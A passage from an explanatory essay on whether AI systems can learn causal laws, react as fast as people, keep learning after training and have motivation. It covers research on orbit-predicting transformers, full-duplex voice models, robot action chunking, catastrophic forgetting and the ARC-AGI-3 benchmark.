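where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. A system that had discovered the law while learning to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples. Instead, its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them in five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

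This test may have been partly unfair. A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its path, so the orbits reveal little about that term in the law. That doesn't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the orbits reveal plenty about.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It seemed to have learned just enough about the board for its original training task.

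*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the planetary failure to the model's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The model started training with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and it never fully learned the arrangement, so its representation of a circular orbit resembled four fuzzy clouds.

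Liu's team gave a transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to its inputs during training so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. The model now predicted orbits well, but when given 100 earlier positions, it still didn't calculate forces accurately. Its internal states contained the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit. This resembles the theory of Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them.

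The researchers then let the model see only the last two positions. This is enough to apply Newton's law, because for a short time step Δt,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM Δt² rₜ / |rₜ|³,

where rₜ is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. Two points are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse. With this restriction, the force could be read from the model's internal states almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 compared with about 0.9 before.

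A change of design was enough to produce something like Newton's law from recordings alone, which suggests the original failure was an engineering gap. But the researchers already knew the law when they chose to show the model two positions, and they knew what to look for inside it. They also used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa's team. A system trying to discover an unknown law would not have these advantages.

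The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions than the force-based one. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's law of force over Kepler's ellipses as long as the planets are left alone. The difference should matter after an intervention such as a collision, when an ellipse fitted to the old path is useless but the law of force still holds. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to work better in such new situations, but they did not test this.

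Human astronomers also had to learn about gravity without moving planets, but they could drop stones and swing pendulums. Newton's great step was to suppose that the same law governed these objects and the planets.

### Practising in a simulator

A system that can't act in the world may be able to act in a simulation of it. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if scientists know the mechanisms, as they often do in physics, they can simulate an intervention and see the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the idea to agents that work through text. Its developers trained a language model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent's actions, so that the model can stand in for the real environment.

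But the simulator may be wrong. Suppose its developers trained it on the film of the two lamps and it learned model A. An agent could then switch X on a million times in the simulator and become certain that Y responds nine times in ten, which would be false in a building wired like model B. Practice in a simulator can reveal consequences that its builders never worked out, but it can't correct the simulator's causal assumptions. Someone has to compare the simulator with the real system to do that.

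Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sees simulation as the missing step in scientific discovery. According to 杨, Zahavy argues in his paper that language models cannot replace human genius because they cannot make the same creative leap. He proposes that AI systems build physical intuition by running embodied simulations in a virtual environment before they derive formulas or write code.

Einstein's route to general relativity, for example, began in 1907, when he imagined a person in free fall and realised they would not feel their own weight. A simulator that ran on Newton's laws could have supplied the same hint, because everything in it would also fall at the same rate. But it could not have shown that Einstein's theory was better, because it would have followed Newton's laws wherever the two theories differ. Astronomers settled that question by observation.

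Zahavy's claim about the creative leap is hard to test. AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs, but a proof starts from accepted axioms, and his claim is about how scientists arrive at new starting points. Even if he is right about today's language models, he proposes a better design as the remedy, so the limit he describes is an engineering gap.

### Agents that can run their own tests

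The theorem's limit on observation doesn't apply to a system that can operate the switch itself. An agent that writes software and suspects that a setting causes crashes can already change it on half of the servers, chosen at random, and compare the results. It can also run experiments in chemistry or medicine if it has access to a laboratory, or to people who will carry out its instructions.

The remaining limit is on what a given agent can reach. Ma and Narayanan accept that digital environments carry far less information than the physical world, and therefore expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, but they regard this as a practical constraint. Nobody may order a random half of teenagers to smoke, and nobody can rerun a financial crisis with a different interest rate. People have to infer the effects of such interventions from observations and background knowledge, and an AI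 system can use the same methods.

Experiments also leave most questions at the highest level of Pearl's hierarchy unanswered. In the medical example, only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate this because they had invented the mechanisms. No trial could measure it directly, because neither a doctor nor a machine can go back and treat a patient who has died.

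## Can AI systems react to events as fast as people do?

An agent that can operate a switch may still operate it too late. Reacting involves several abilities that can fail separately. A cook needs speed to catch a falling glass, but she also has to be interruptible, so that she stops chopping when someone shouts, and to notice smoke even though nobody asked her to watch for it. A chess program on a fast computer has speed, but it wouldn't notice a fire or stop playing because of one. Adapting over days is a separate issue because it depends on whether a system can learn after training.

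### How fast people react

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average, or 213 ms after subtracting the delays of the screen and mouse.

People take longer to respond when they have to decide something. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that uttering a prepared vowel takes at least about 200 ms, and choosing between two prepared responses takes 350 ms. According to *Breathing for answering*, people need 600 to 1,200 ms to start naming an object in a picture and about 1,500 ms to start a simple sentence about an action.

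The gap between speakers in a conversation is typically only about 200 ms. People can't be waiting for silence before they compose a reply, because it takes about 200 ms just to recognise that a silence has begun. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict how a sentence will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking.

The 200 ms figure is only a rough guide. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 ms. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that many quick turns are only a "mhm" or begin with a filler. So 200 ms is a reasonable standard for starting to speak, but too strict for a considered answer.

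### Why a chat model is slow and deaf while it answers

An ordinary chat model processes the user's input only once it is complete, then produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. It receives no new input during this time. If the user realises halfway through the answer that she gave the wrong date, the model can't take the correction into account until it finishes or she stops it.

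A simple delay budget shows how much a model can do in 200 ms. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory, meaning the ones the model uses for that token. Suppose there are 100 billion of them, stored in one byte each, and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second. Then

time per token = (100 × 10⁹ bytes) / (8 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 12.5 ms,

and 200 ms allow 16 tokens, or about one short sentence. This leaves out the time needed to process the input, send data over a network and turn text into sound.

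If eight such chips each hold an eighth of the model and read at the same time, a token takes about 1.6 ms and the budget rises to 128 tokens. The real gain is smaller because the chips must keep exchanging results. A smaller model also helps. *Interaction Models* describes a system for live conversation from the AI company Thinking Machines. The system has 12 billion active parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, a single chip could read them all in 1.5 ms. The company says its larger models are still too slow for live use.

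People speak about three or four tokens a second, so even the slowest of these set-ups could keep up once it started talking. The wait depends much more on what the model does before its first word. A thousand tokens of hidden reasoning would take 12.5 seconds on one chip and at least 1.6 seconds on eight. In tests reported by Thinking Machines, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.57 seconds to respond with minimal reasoning and 0.94 seconds with high reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0 took 1.18 and 1.63 seconds, respectively.

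### Speech models that listen while they talk

Earlier voice systems added a turn detector, a small program that estimated when the user had finished speaking and only then started the language model. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* that starting the model too soon cuts the user off, while starting it too late makes the system sluggish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* adds that a short pause or background noise could cause the detector to make mistakes.

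GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, does without the detector. It is a full-duplex model, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. The Thinking Machines system does this by dividing time into slices:

1. The model receives 200 ms of sound and video.
2. It adds them to a running record of the conversation, which includes its own speech.
3. It generates the next 200 ms of output, which may be silence.
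4. It goes back to the first step.

Goedecke, a software engineer, points out on his blog that such a model still switches between reading tokens and producing them, rather than listening and speaking at once. But it switches so often that an interruption can reach it in the middle of a sentence.

A fast model has little time to think, so both companies pair it with a slower one. The fast model passes hard questions to the slower model and keeps the conversation going while the user waits for the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that GPT-Live uses GPT-5.5 in this way. With its help, GPT-Live scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice mode.

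Tests show that a full-duplex model can respond faster than a person. The main difficulty is telling a pause from the end of a speaker's turn. The table gives results from *IndicFDB* (2026), which tested voice systems in ten languages, and *D2* (2026), which presents an openly published speech model.

| System | Tested in | Average delay before responding | Pauses during which it correctly stayed silent |
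|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | *IndicFDB* | 0.07–0.28 s | 24–74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | *IndicFDB* | 1.13–1.40 s | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | *D2* | 0.52 s | 21% |
| BayLing-Duplex | *D2* | 5.57 s | 72% |

GPT-Live was faster than the human reference in nine of the ten languages, but it often started talking when the speaker had only paused. Gemini never did this, but it replied after a delay that most people would find awkward.

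A voice agent can also make a sound quickly but take longer to give an answer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) measured how long a listener waited for a reply with content. For GPT-Live, the wait was 2.4 seconds, though the system's own timestamps showed 0.8. GPT-Live was not clearly faster than two older designs that pass speech through a chain of separate programs, and looking something up with a tool added about a second in all three.

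GPT-Live did listen better. It misheard 2.9% of the sums of money, compared with about 13% for the others. When the other party corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred", GPT-Live used the new figure whenever it mentioned the amount, while the older designs mostly kept using the old one.

Keeping track of unfinished work after an interruption is harder for voice agents than stopping talking. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) gave five agents tasks to carry out during a conversation. GPT-Live resumed after an interruption 90% of the time, and none of the other four did so more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Live successfully handled 70% of the changes people made to their requests, but scored only 15% on reporting all the results it was supposed to give them. All five agents were slower when a task needed several tools.

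### Noticing what nobody asked about

A system that listens continuously can still fail to respond to something important. For *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short monologues, each in several versions that differed by one sentence. In that sentence, the speaker made a neutral remark, asked the model a question, stated something false or announced a dangerous action. The researchers cut the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so that a pause wouldn't prompt a reply, and counted how often each model began to speak within four seconds.

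PersonaPlex, an open model from Nvidia, spoke up after 10% of neutral remarks and 34% of questions, but after only 7% of false claims and 16% of dangerous plans. When a neutral remark was followed by 1.5 seconds of silence, it spoke up 83% of the time. When the speaker asked at the start to be interrupted if anything was unsafe, the model spoke up almost as often after neutral remarks (6%) as after dangerous plans (7%).

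The researchers then left ten seconds of silence after the key sentence, which gave the models plenty of time to reply. PersonaPlex nearly always said something, but it challenged the claim in only 15% of its replies to false claims and gave a warning in only 7% of its replies to dangerous plans. Another open model, Moshi, did about as badly.

Peng and colleagues did not test GPT-Live or compare the models with human listeners, who also let many false claims pass. But few people would stay silent about nearly every danger. The researchers did not establish whether the models fail to recognise the problem or recognise it and carry on. Text chatbots can often spot a false claim or a hazard when asked, so language models in general don't lack this ability. Developers would have to make the models use it when deciding whether to speak, which looks like an engineering gap.

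Commercial voice systems have a similar weakness. In *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Grok Voice scored 0.66 and 0.69 out of 5 for what they said on tests of proactive initiation. Thinking Machines gives the example of a user who asks a voice assistant to count her push-ups. The assistant may answer "Sure thing!" and then say nothing, because it is waiting for a sound to signal its turn. The company trained its own model to speak in response to what it sees, and says that no other model can do such tasks in any meaningful way, though it chose and adapted the tests itself.

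Developers don't need to keep a large model running all the time to catch events. A small program can watch for them and wake the model when one occurs. For example:

1. A monitoring program checks a website's error rate once a second.
2. When the rate passes a set level, the program sends the model the recent error messages.
3. The model works out what is wrong, acts, and stops running until the next alarm.

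The reaction takes at most a second plus the model's working time. But the program starts the model only for events its designers thought of. If customers start receiving each other's invoices and no error appears, the model never runs. The old turn detectors had the same weakness because they responded only to silence, and Thinking Machines objects that such components are much less intelligent than the model they control. Designers can instead use a small neural network to watch for events, or run the large model every minute to check for them. Both will catch more events, but they will also cause more false alarms or cost more.

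### Robots that plan while they move

Slow responses from a chatbot make people wait, but in a robot they can cause physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the typical computing delay of large models of this kind at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

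Motors need new commands more often than that, so the model plans a block of movements at a time. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out one block and then stands still until the next is ready. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the result as stop-and-go motion. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) avoids the stops by overlapping the two activities:

1. The model plans a block of movements from the latest images and the positions of the joints.
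2. The robot carries out the first part of the block, then the model starts to plan the next one.
3. Planning takes 80 ms on a consumer graphics card. Meanwhile, the robot uses the movements left over from the old block.
4. When the new block is ready, the robot skips the steps whose time has already passed and carries on from there.

At 30 movements a second, 80 ms is 2.4 steps, so the robot would need three steps in reserve.

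This makes the robot move smoothly but doesn't necessarily make it react quickly. Suppose it starts a new plan every 500 ms. If a cup tips over just after the robot has taken its images, up to 500 ms pass before it takes the next ones, and another 80 ms before the new plan is ready. The total of 580 ms is more than twice as long as people needed to press a button. If the robot started each plan as soon as it finished the last, the longest wait would be about 160 ms, plus the delays of the camera and motors.

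The blocks also have to fit together. A robot that switches straight to each new block may jerk, because the model based the block on images that are already out of date. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) keeps the movements that the robot will certainly make during planning and generates the rest to follow on from them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. According to *VLASH* (2025), this extra work takes time, which makes the plan even more out of date. *VLASH* instead plans from the state the robot will be in when the new block starts. *FutureRTC* still found jerky movement with both methods, and also predicts what the robot's cameras will show when the new block starts. These systems are beginning to anticipate, as people do in conversation when they prepare for the end of a sentence before hearing it.

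Other designers divide the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. The planner, a large vision-language model, interprets the scene and the task. The controller, a much smaller network, adjusts the movements many times between the planner's updates. *RAVEL* (2026) cites HiRT as a hierarchical system of this kind. *RAVEL*'s own system continuously refines the upcoming movements while its vision-language part updates at its own rate. A fast controller can tighten a slipping grip without waiting for the planner. But if someone takes away the box the robot was about to fill, the controller follows the old plan until the planner updates it.

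### Delays that nobody can remove

No signal travels faster than light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. A robot that depends on a data centre 5,000 kilometres away therefore needs at least 50 ms to send a picture and get a command back. Developers can put the computer inside the robot, but they then have less power and space for it. People have signal delays too, because even their fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, or roughly 10 ms per metre.

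Deliberation also takes time, because a computer or a brain can't finish a chain of steps without doing each of them. For people choosing among *n* equally likely options, psychologists describe the delay with Hick's law, which in its simplest form is

T = a + b log₂ n.

Levinson and Torreira's figures of 200 ms for one prepared response and 350 ms for two give *a* = 200 and *b* = 150. Four options would then take about 500 ms. People are also less accurate when they react faster. In the button-pressing experiment, Woods and colleagues found that people who reacted faster made more false alarms, partly because some pressed before they had seen anything. GPT-Live makes a similar mistake when it speaks during pauses.

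The trade-off between speed and deliberation is principled, but it applies to people as well as AI systems. How much computation fits into 200 ms depends on the hardware, and the eight chips in the delay budget allow eight times as much as one. Many systems could also become both faster and more accurate, because they don't yet use their time well. In *HiThink Turn* (2026), a speech system responded as soon as a user's words made it clear that they were interrupting, without waiting for the whole sentence. This cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds, and the success rate rose from 89% to 98% with the same underlying model.

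### Does fast action need continuous contact with the world?

Some critics think making computers faster would not be enough. The philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated their view in 1995 with the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two weights swing outwards and, through a linkage, close the steam valve a little. This slows the engine, so the weights drop and the valve opens again. The engine and the weights affect each other all the time, without the governor measuring the speed, working out a correction and then applying it.

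On this view, skilled movement works the same way, with body and surroundings continuously affecting each other. A system that takes a picture, makes a plan and then acts is always responding to a world that has already changed. It could update more often, but it would still sense, plan and act in separate steps.

The robot results give this argument some support, because the jerks between blocks come from the mismatch it describes. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also warns that planning during movement can make a robot perform substantially worse. But engineers have reduced the problem on ordinary digital computers by changing when the model plans and what it predicts. If a ball moves a centimetre in 10 ms, a controller that updates every millisecond is at most a millimetre behind, and it can correct for that by predicting the ball's motion. Adding human video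 or more robot data also raised success rates on unfamiliar tasks without closer coupling, so poor coupling can't explain all the earlier failures.

People also react with a delay, taking about 200 ms to respond to a flash of light. Levinson and Torreira consider a theory that speakers time their turns the way some fireflies time their flashes, with each flash resetting the rhythm of neighbouring fireflies. They reject it as the main explanation because turns vary too much in length, and because people can tap in time together without waiting to hear each other's taps. However, they allow that syllables may provide a basic beat.

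The argument is more convincing about the body. When a runner lands on a loose stone, her tendons stretch and push back before a nerve signal could reach her brain and return. No software, however fast, can give a rigid metal leg this response. A robot needs springs or flexible joints for that, and engineers know how to build both.

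## Can AI systems go on learning after training?

A robot can react quickly enough to catch a slipping cup and still not learn to hold it better the next day. Most AI systems don't change unless their developer trains them again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, puts the interval between such updates at weeks to months.

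### Why developers freeze the parameters

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. When a neural network trains on something new, it tends to lose what it learned before. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. With both parameters at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A new example then requires the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Training raises the first parameter to 3, which changes the answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 4.

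Parameters of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both examples, so the model had enough capacity for both. Training missed this solution because it no longer included the old example. A common remedy, called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training. This helps, but nobody can rehearse everything a large model has learned. *CLaaS* (2026), which presents a system for learning from feedback during use, cites evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones.

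Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of picture. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Many units in such networks end up giving the same output whatever the input, so further training can't correct them. Resetting a few little-used units at a time kept the networks able to learn. The experiments used networks far smaller than a language model, but they suggest that the standard training procedure causes the problem, and engineers can change that procedure.

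Developers would have reasons to freeze a model even if it never forgot anything. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and, sometimes, outside approval all apply to one exact set of weights, and changing the weights voids them. The paper proposes a way for a model to update itself without changing the released file. But learning changes the model's behavior even if the file stays the same, so the old tests may not cover the new behavior. Users can also teach a system bad habits. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after users got it to post racist messages.

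### Context, notes and parameters

A system with frozen parameters can still learn during use. If a user explains the rules of a new card game, the model can apply them immediately because the explanation is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This doesn't overwrite anything the model learned before, and the exact wording stays available. However, the window has a limited size, and its contents disappear when the conversation ends.

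Information can last longer in external notes. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes agents that store past interactions and add the relevant parts to the model's input at each step. People can read, correct or delete such notes, and another model can use them. Agno, an agent-software company, says that a small model's score on a set of public puzzle games rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when the model had notes from a stronger one. Notes about a game may contain its solution, so this result is better evidence that files can transfer knowledge between models than that the small model got better at playing.

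Notes help only if the system finds the right one. A system that doesn't notice that today's complaint resembles one from last year won't look up the old note. Notes also hold only what the system can put into words or code, which looks like Polanyi's problem again. Code eases this problem somewhat, because a system that can't describe how to balance a bicycle may still be able to save a program that does it.

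Training changes the model's parameters, so it can use what it has learned without looking anything up. This suits skills that draw on thousands of examples. A model with a Hungarian grammar in its notes could translate slowly, rule by rule, whereas one trained on Hungarian can write it directly. But changes to the parameters are hard to inspect or undo, and a model that serves millions of people could pass on to one customer what it learned from another.

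### Does human data set a ceiling?

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want systems to learn mainly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data contain only what people already know, so a system that imitates people can't go beyond that. An agent that acts and sees the results produces new data, and as it improves, it reaches situations that no person has recorded.

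They illustrate this with a system that learned to reason from the writings of its time. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To correct these explanations, it would have had to make predictions, act on them and find out that they were wrong, because more text from the same period would not have corrected them.

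The ceiling is higher than the best individual, however. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A system that follows the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

It beats all three without any experience of its own. It could also combine a finding from chemistry with one from medicine when no single person had read both. But pure imitation is still limited, because it can't supply facts that the human record neither contains nor implies.

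Developers now train most leading systems by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof-checking program. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that agents that choose actions by predicting human language stay within human ways of doing things, except when further training has pushed the model away from the human pattern. How much reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the reward. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a teacher may not know for years whether a lesson did any good. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements in the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, which would help where someone can take the measurement soon enough.

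People who agree that AI systems need to learn from experience still disagree about whether to start from a language model. In a 2025 interview, Sutton rejected that starting point, partly because predicting the next word gives a system no goal in the world. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that language models supply the knowledge that makes learning from experience practical. A calculation supports Patel. A learner that picks each of ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing one particular answer, so it will almost certainly never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and training can build on that success.

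Go is the best example on Sutton's side. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves in 2017, played only against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so learning from human games may not have been what held AlphaGo back. Every game of Go also ends in a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games in days. A robot nurse would have neither advantage, so there would be good reason to train it first on what people have written about nursing.

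### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun's favourite evidence that AI systems are missing something is how quickly people learn. In October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He concluded that language has turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard.

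A few hours is an underestimate. Britain's driving agency gives an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. More importantly, counting only driving hours leaves out what the teenager learned before her first lesson. LeCun's own estimate of 16,000 waking hours by the age of four implies roughly 85,000 by the age of 17. By then she has learned to recognise pedestrians, steer a bicycle, expect a child to run after a ball, and understand an instructor who says "slow down".

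She also inherits a brain shaped by evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or at most 750 megabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes up over 100 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a stored record of the world, and certainly nothing about cars. It could still specify a very good way of learning from few examples. Engineers have also designed cars and roads for human eyes, hands and reaction times, which makes a person's task easier.

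How much of this to count depends on the question. If we want to know how fast an already trained learner picks up a new task, we should leave out both the teenager's childhood and the machine's earlier training. The fair comparison is then between her 67 hours and, for example, the five minutes of demonstrations per task after which Generalist says its robot model succeeded 83% of the time, though driving is much harder than opening a jar. If we want to know how much experience a learner needs in total, we should count all of it. Her 85,000 hours come to less than ten years, while Goldberg's figure for how long a person would take to read and view what a large vision-language model trains on is 100,000 years. By that measure people need far less experience, although nobody knows how to account for evolution.

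The example shows a large difference in efficiency in the second sense, not that machines can't drive. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. LeCun's remedy is a better kind of model, so on his account, too, the difference is an engineering gap.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Games that nobody has played before allow a cleaner test of how fast a trained system learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 such games, built by François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. Each game's levels introduce new rules and combine them with earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that random play would solve a level at most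 once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

S = (h / a)²,

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is a typical number for people who completed the level. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. An uncompleted level gets nothing, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

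| 2026 | Model | Setup | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from an April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The July record is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

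The claim that people solve 100% of these games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public games that an average tester would score 48%.

OpenAI's experiment also shows that performance depends heavily on what the system keeps. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and could see only its past moves and short notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part was deleted too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.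 The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the public games are easier than the private ones. Chollet considered such settings fair if they are general features available to every customer.

Astra's results suggest the same explanation. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with its hidden reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with it set to low, perhaps because thoughts it wrote in its visible reply carried over to the next move. With OpenAI's context management, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Its parameters stayed frozen, so all this learning took place in the context window.

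ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even once the systems could solve the games. At its highest setting and with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did worse on price, as the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 to $18 for a human tester.

It is unclear how new these games were to the models. The format became public before developers finished Opus 5, and they may have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Astra. ARC Prize had seen signs of prior familiarity on an earlier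 benchmark in the series, where Gemini 3 used the correct code for each colour without having been given it.

The early scores near zero are also hard to interpret. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the benchmark's private games, cleared every level of these copies. The comparison is loose, because the private games are harder, the copies couldn't reproduce all the spatial puzzles, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, the low scores in March may have been partly due to how the games presented information. Hand-made helper software also raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but left it at 0% in another.

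ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nothing changes until the player moves, unlike in a kitchen or a stock exchange. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, calls for tests that go against players' familiar assumptions and require them to gather evidence over longer periods. A system also starts each game from scratch, so the benchmark can't show whether it would still have a skill a month later.

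### Writing new knowledge into the parameters

Lasting skills that notes can't hold will probably require updates to the parameters, and researchers have made progress on limiting the damage these updates cause. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains models on one fact after another, so each update starts from parameters that earlier updates have changed. Models can recite a new fact more easily than they can use it. Training on varied examples of a fact helps a model answer new questions about it more than repeating the same sentence does.

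The paper also cites evidence that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model. A low-rank update moves it less. It leaves a large table of parameters W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A.

Teaching a trained model new facts can make it lose much of what it already knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% after low-rank updates. It fell by only 11% when the researchers updated just the few entries in a special memory layer that the new facts used most, and the model learned the facts equally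 well. To use this method, developers would have to build such a layer into the model.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, trains on the result, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. It answered 32.7% correctly before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its own material, which reinforcement learning had improved. But when it trained on many passages in turn, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

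*CLaaS* uses feedback on what a system does in deployment, and rehearses earlier experiences to limit forgetting. A commercial product already learned from use in 2025. Cursor, a code editor, released new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

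0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to stay silent when *p* is below 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Autocomplete is an unusually easy case, since each suggestion gets a verdict within seconds. An assistant that drafts a contract might wait years to find out whether a clause holds up in court.

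## Does motivation require a living body?

Cursor's autocomplete followed a reward that the company had chosen, and nobody supposes it was upset when programmers rejected its suggestions. Some critics think every AI system is like this. They say it may pursue a goal very effectively, but the goal is someone else's, because only a living thing can want something for itself.

### Three meanings of motivation

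A woman lost in a desert walks towards a well. If a rock is in her way, she goes round it, and if the well is dry, she looks for another. This is goal-directed behaviour. The goal is also her own, since she is the one who will die without water. She also feels her desire for water, as thirst.

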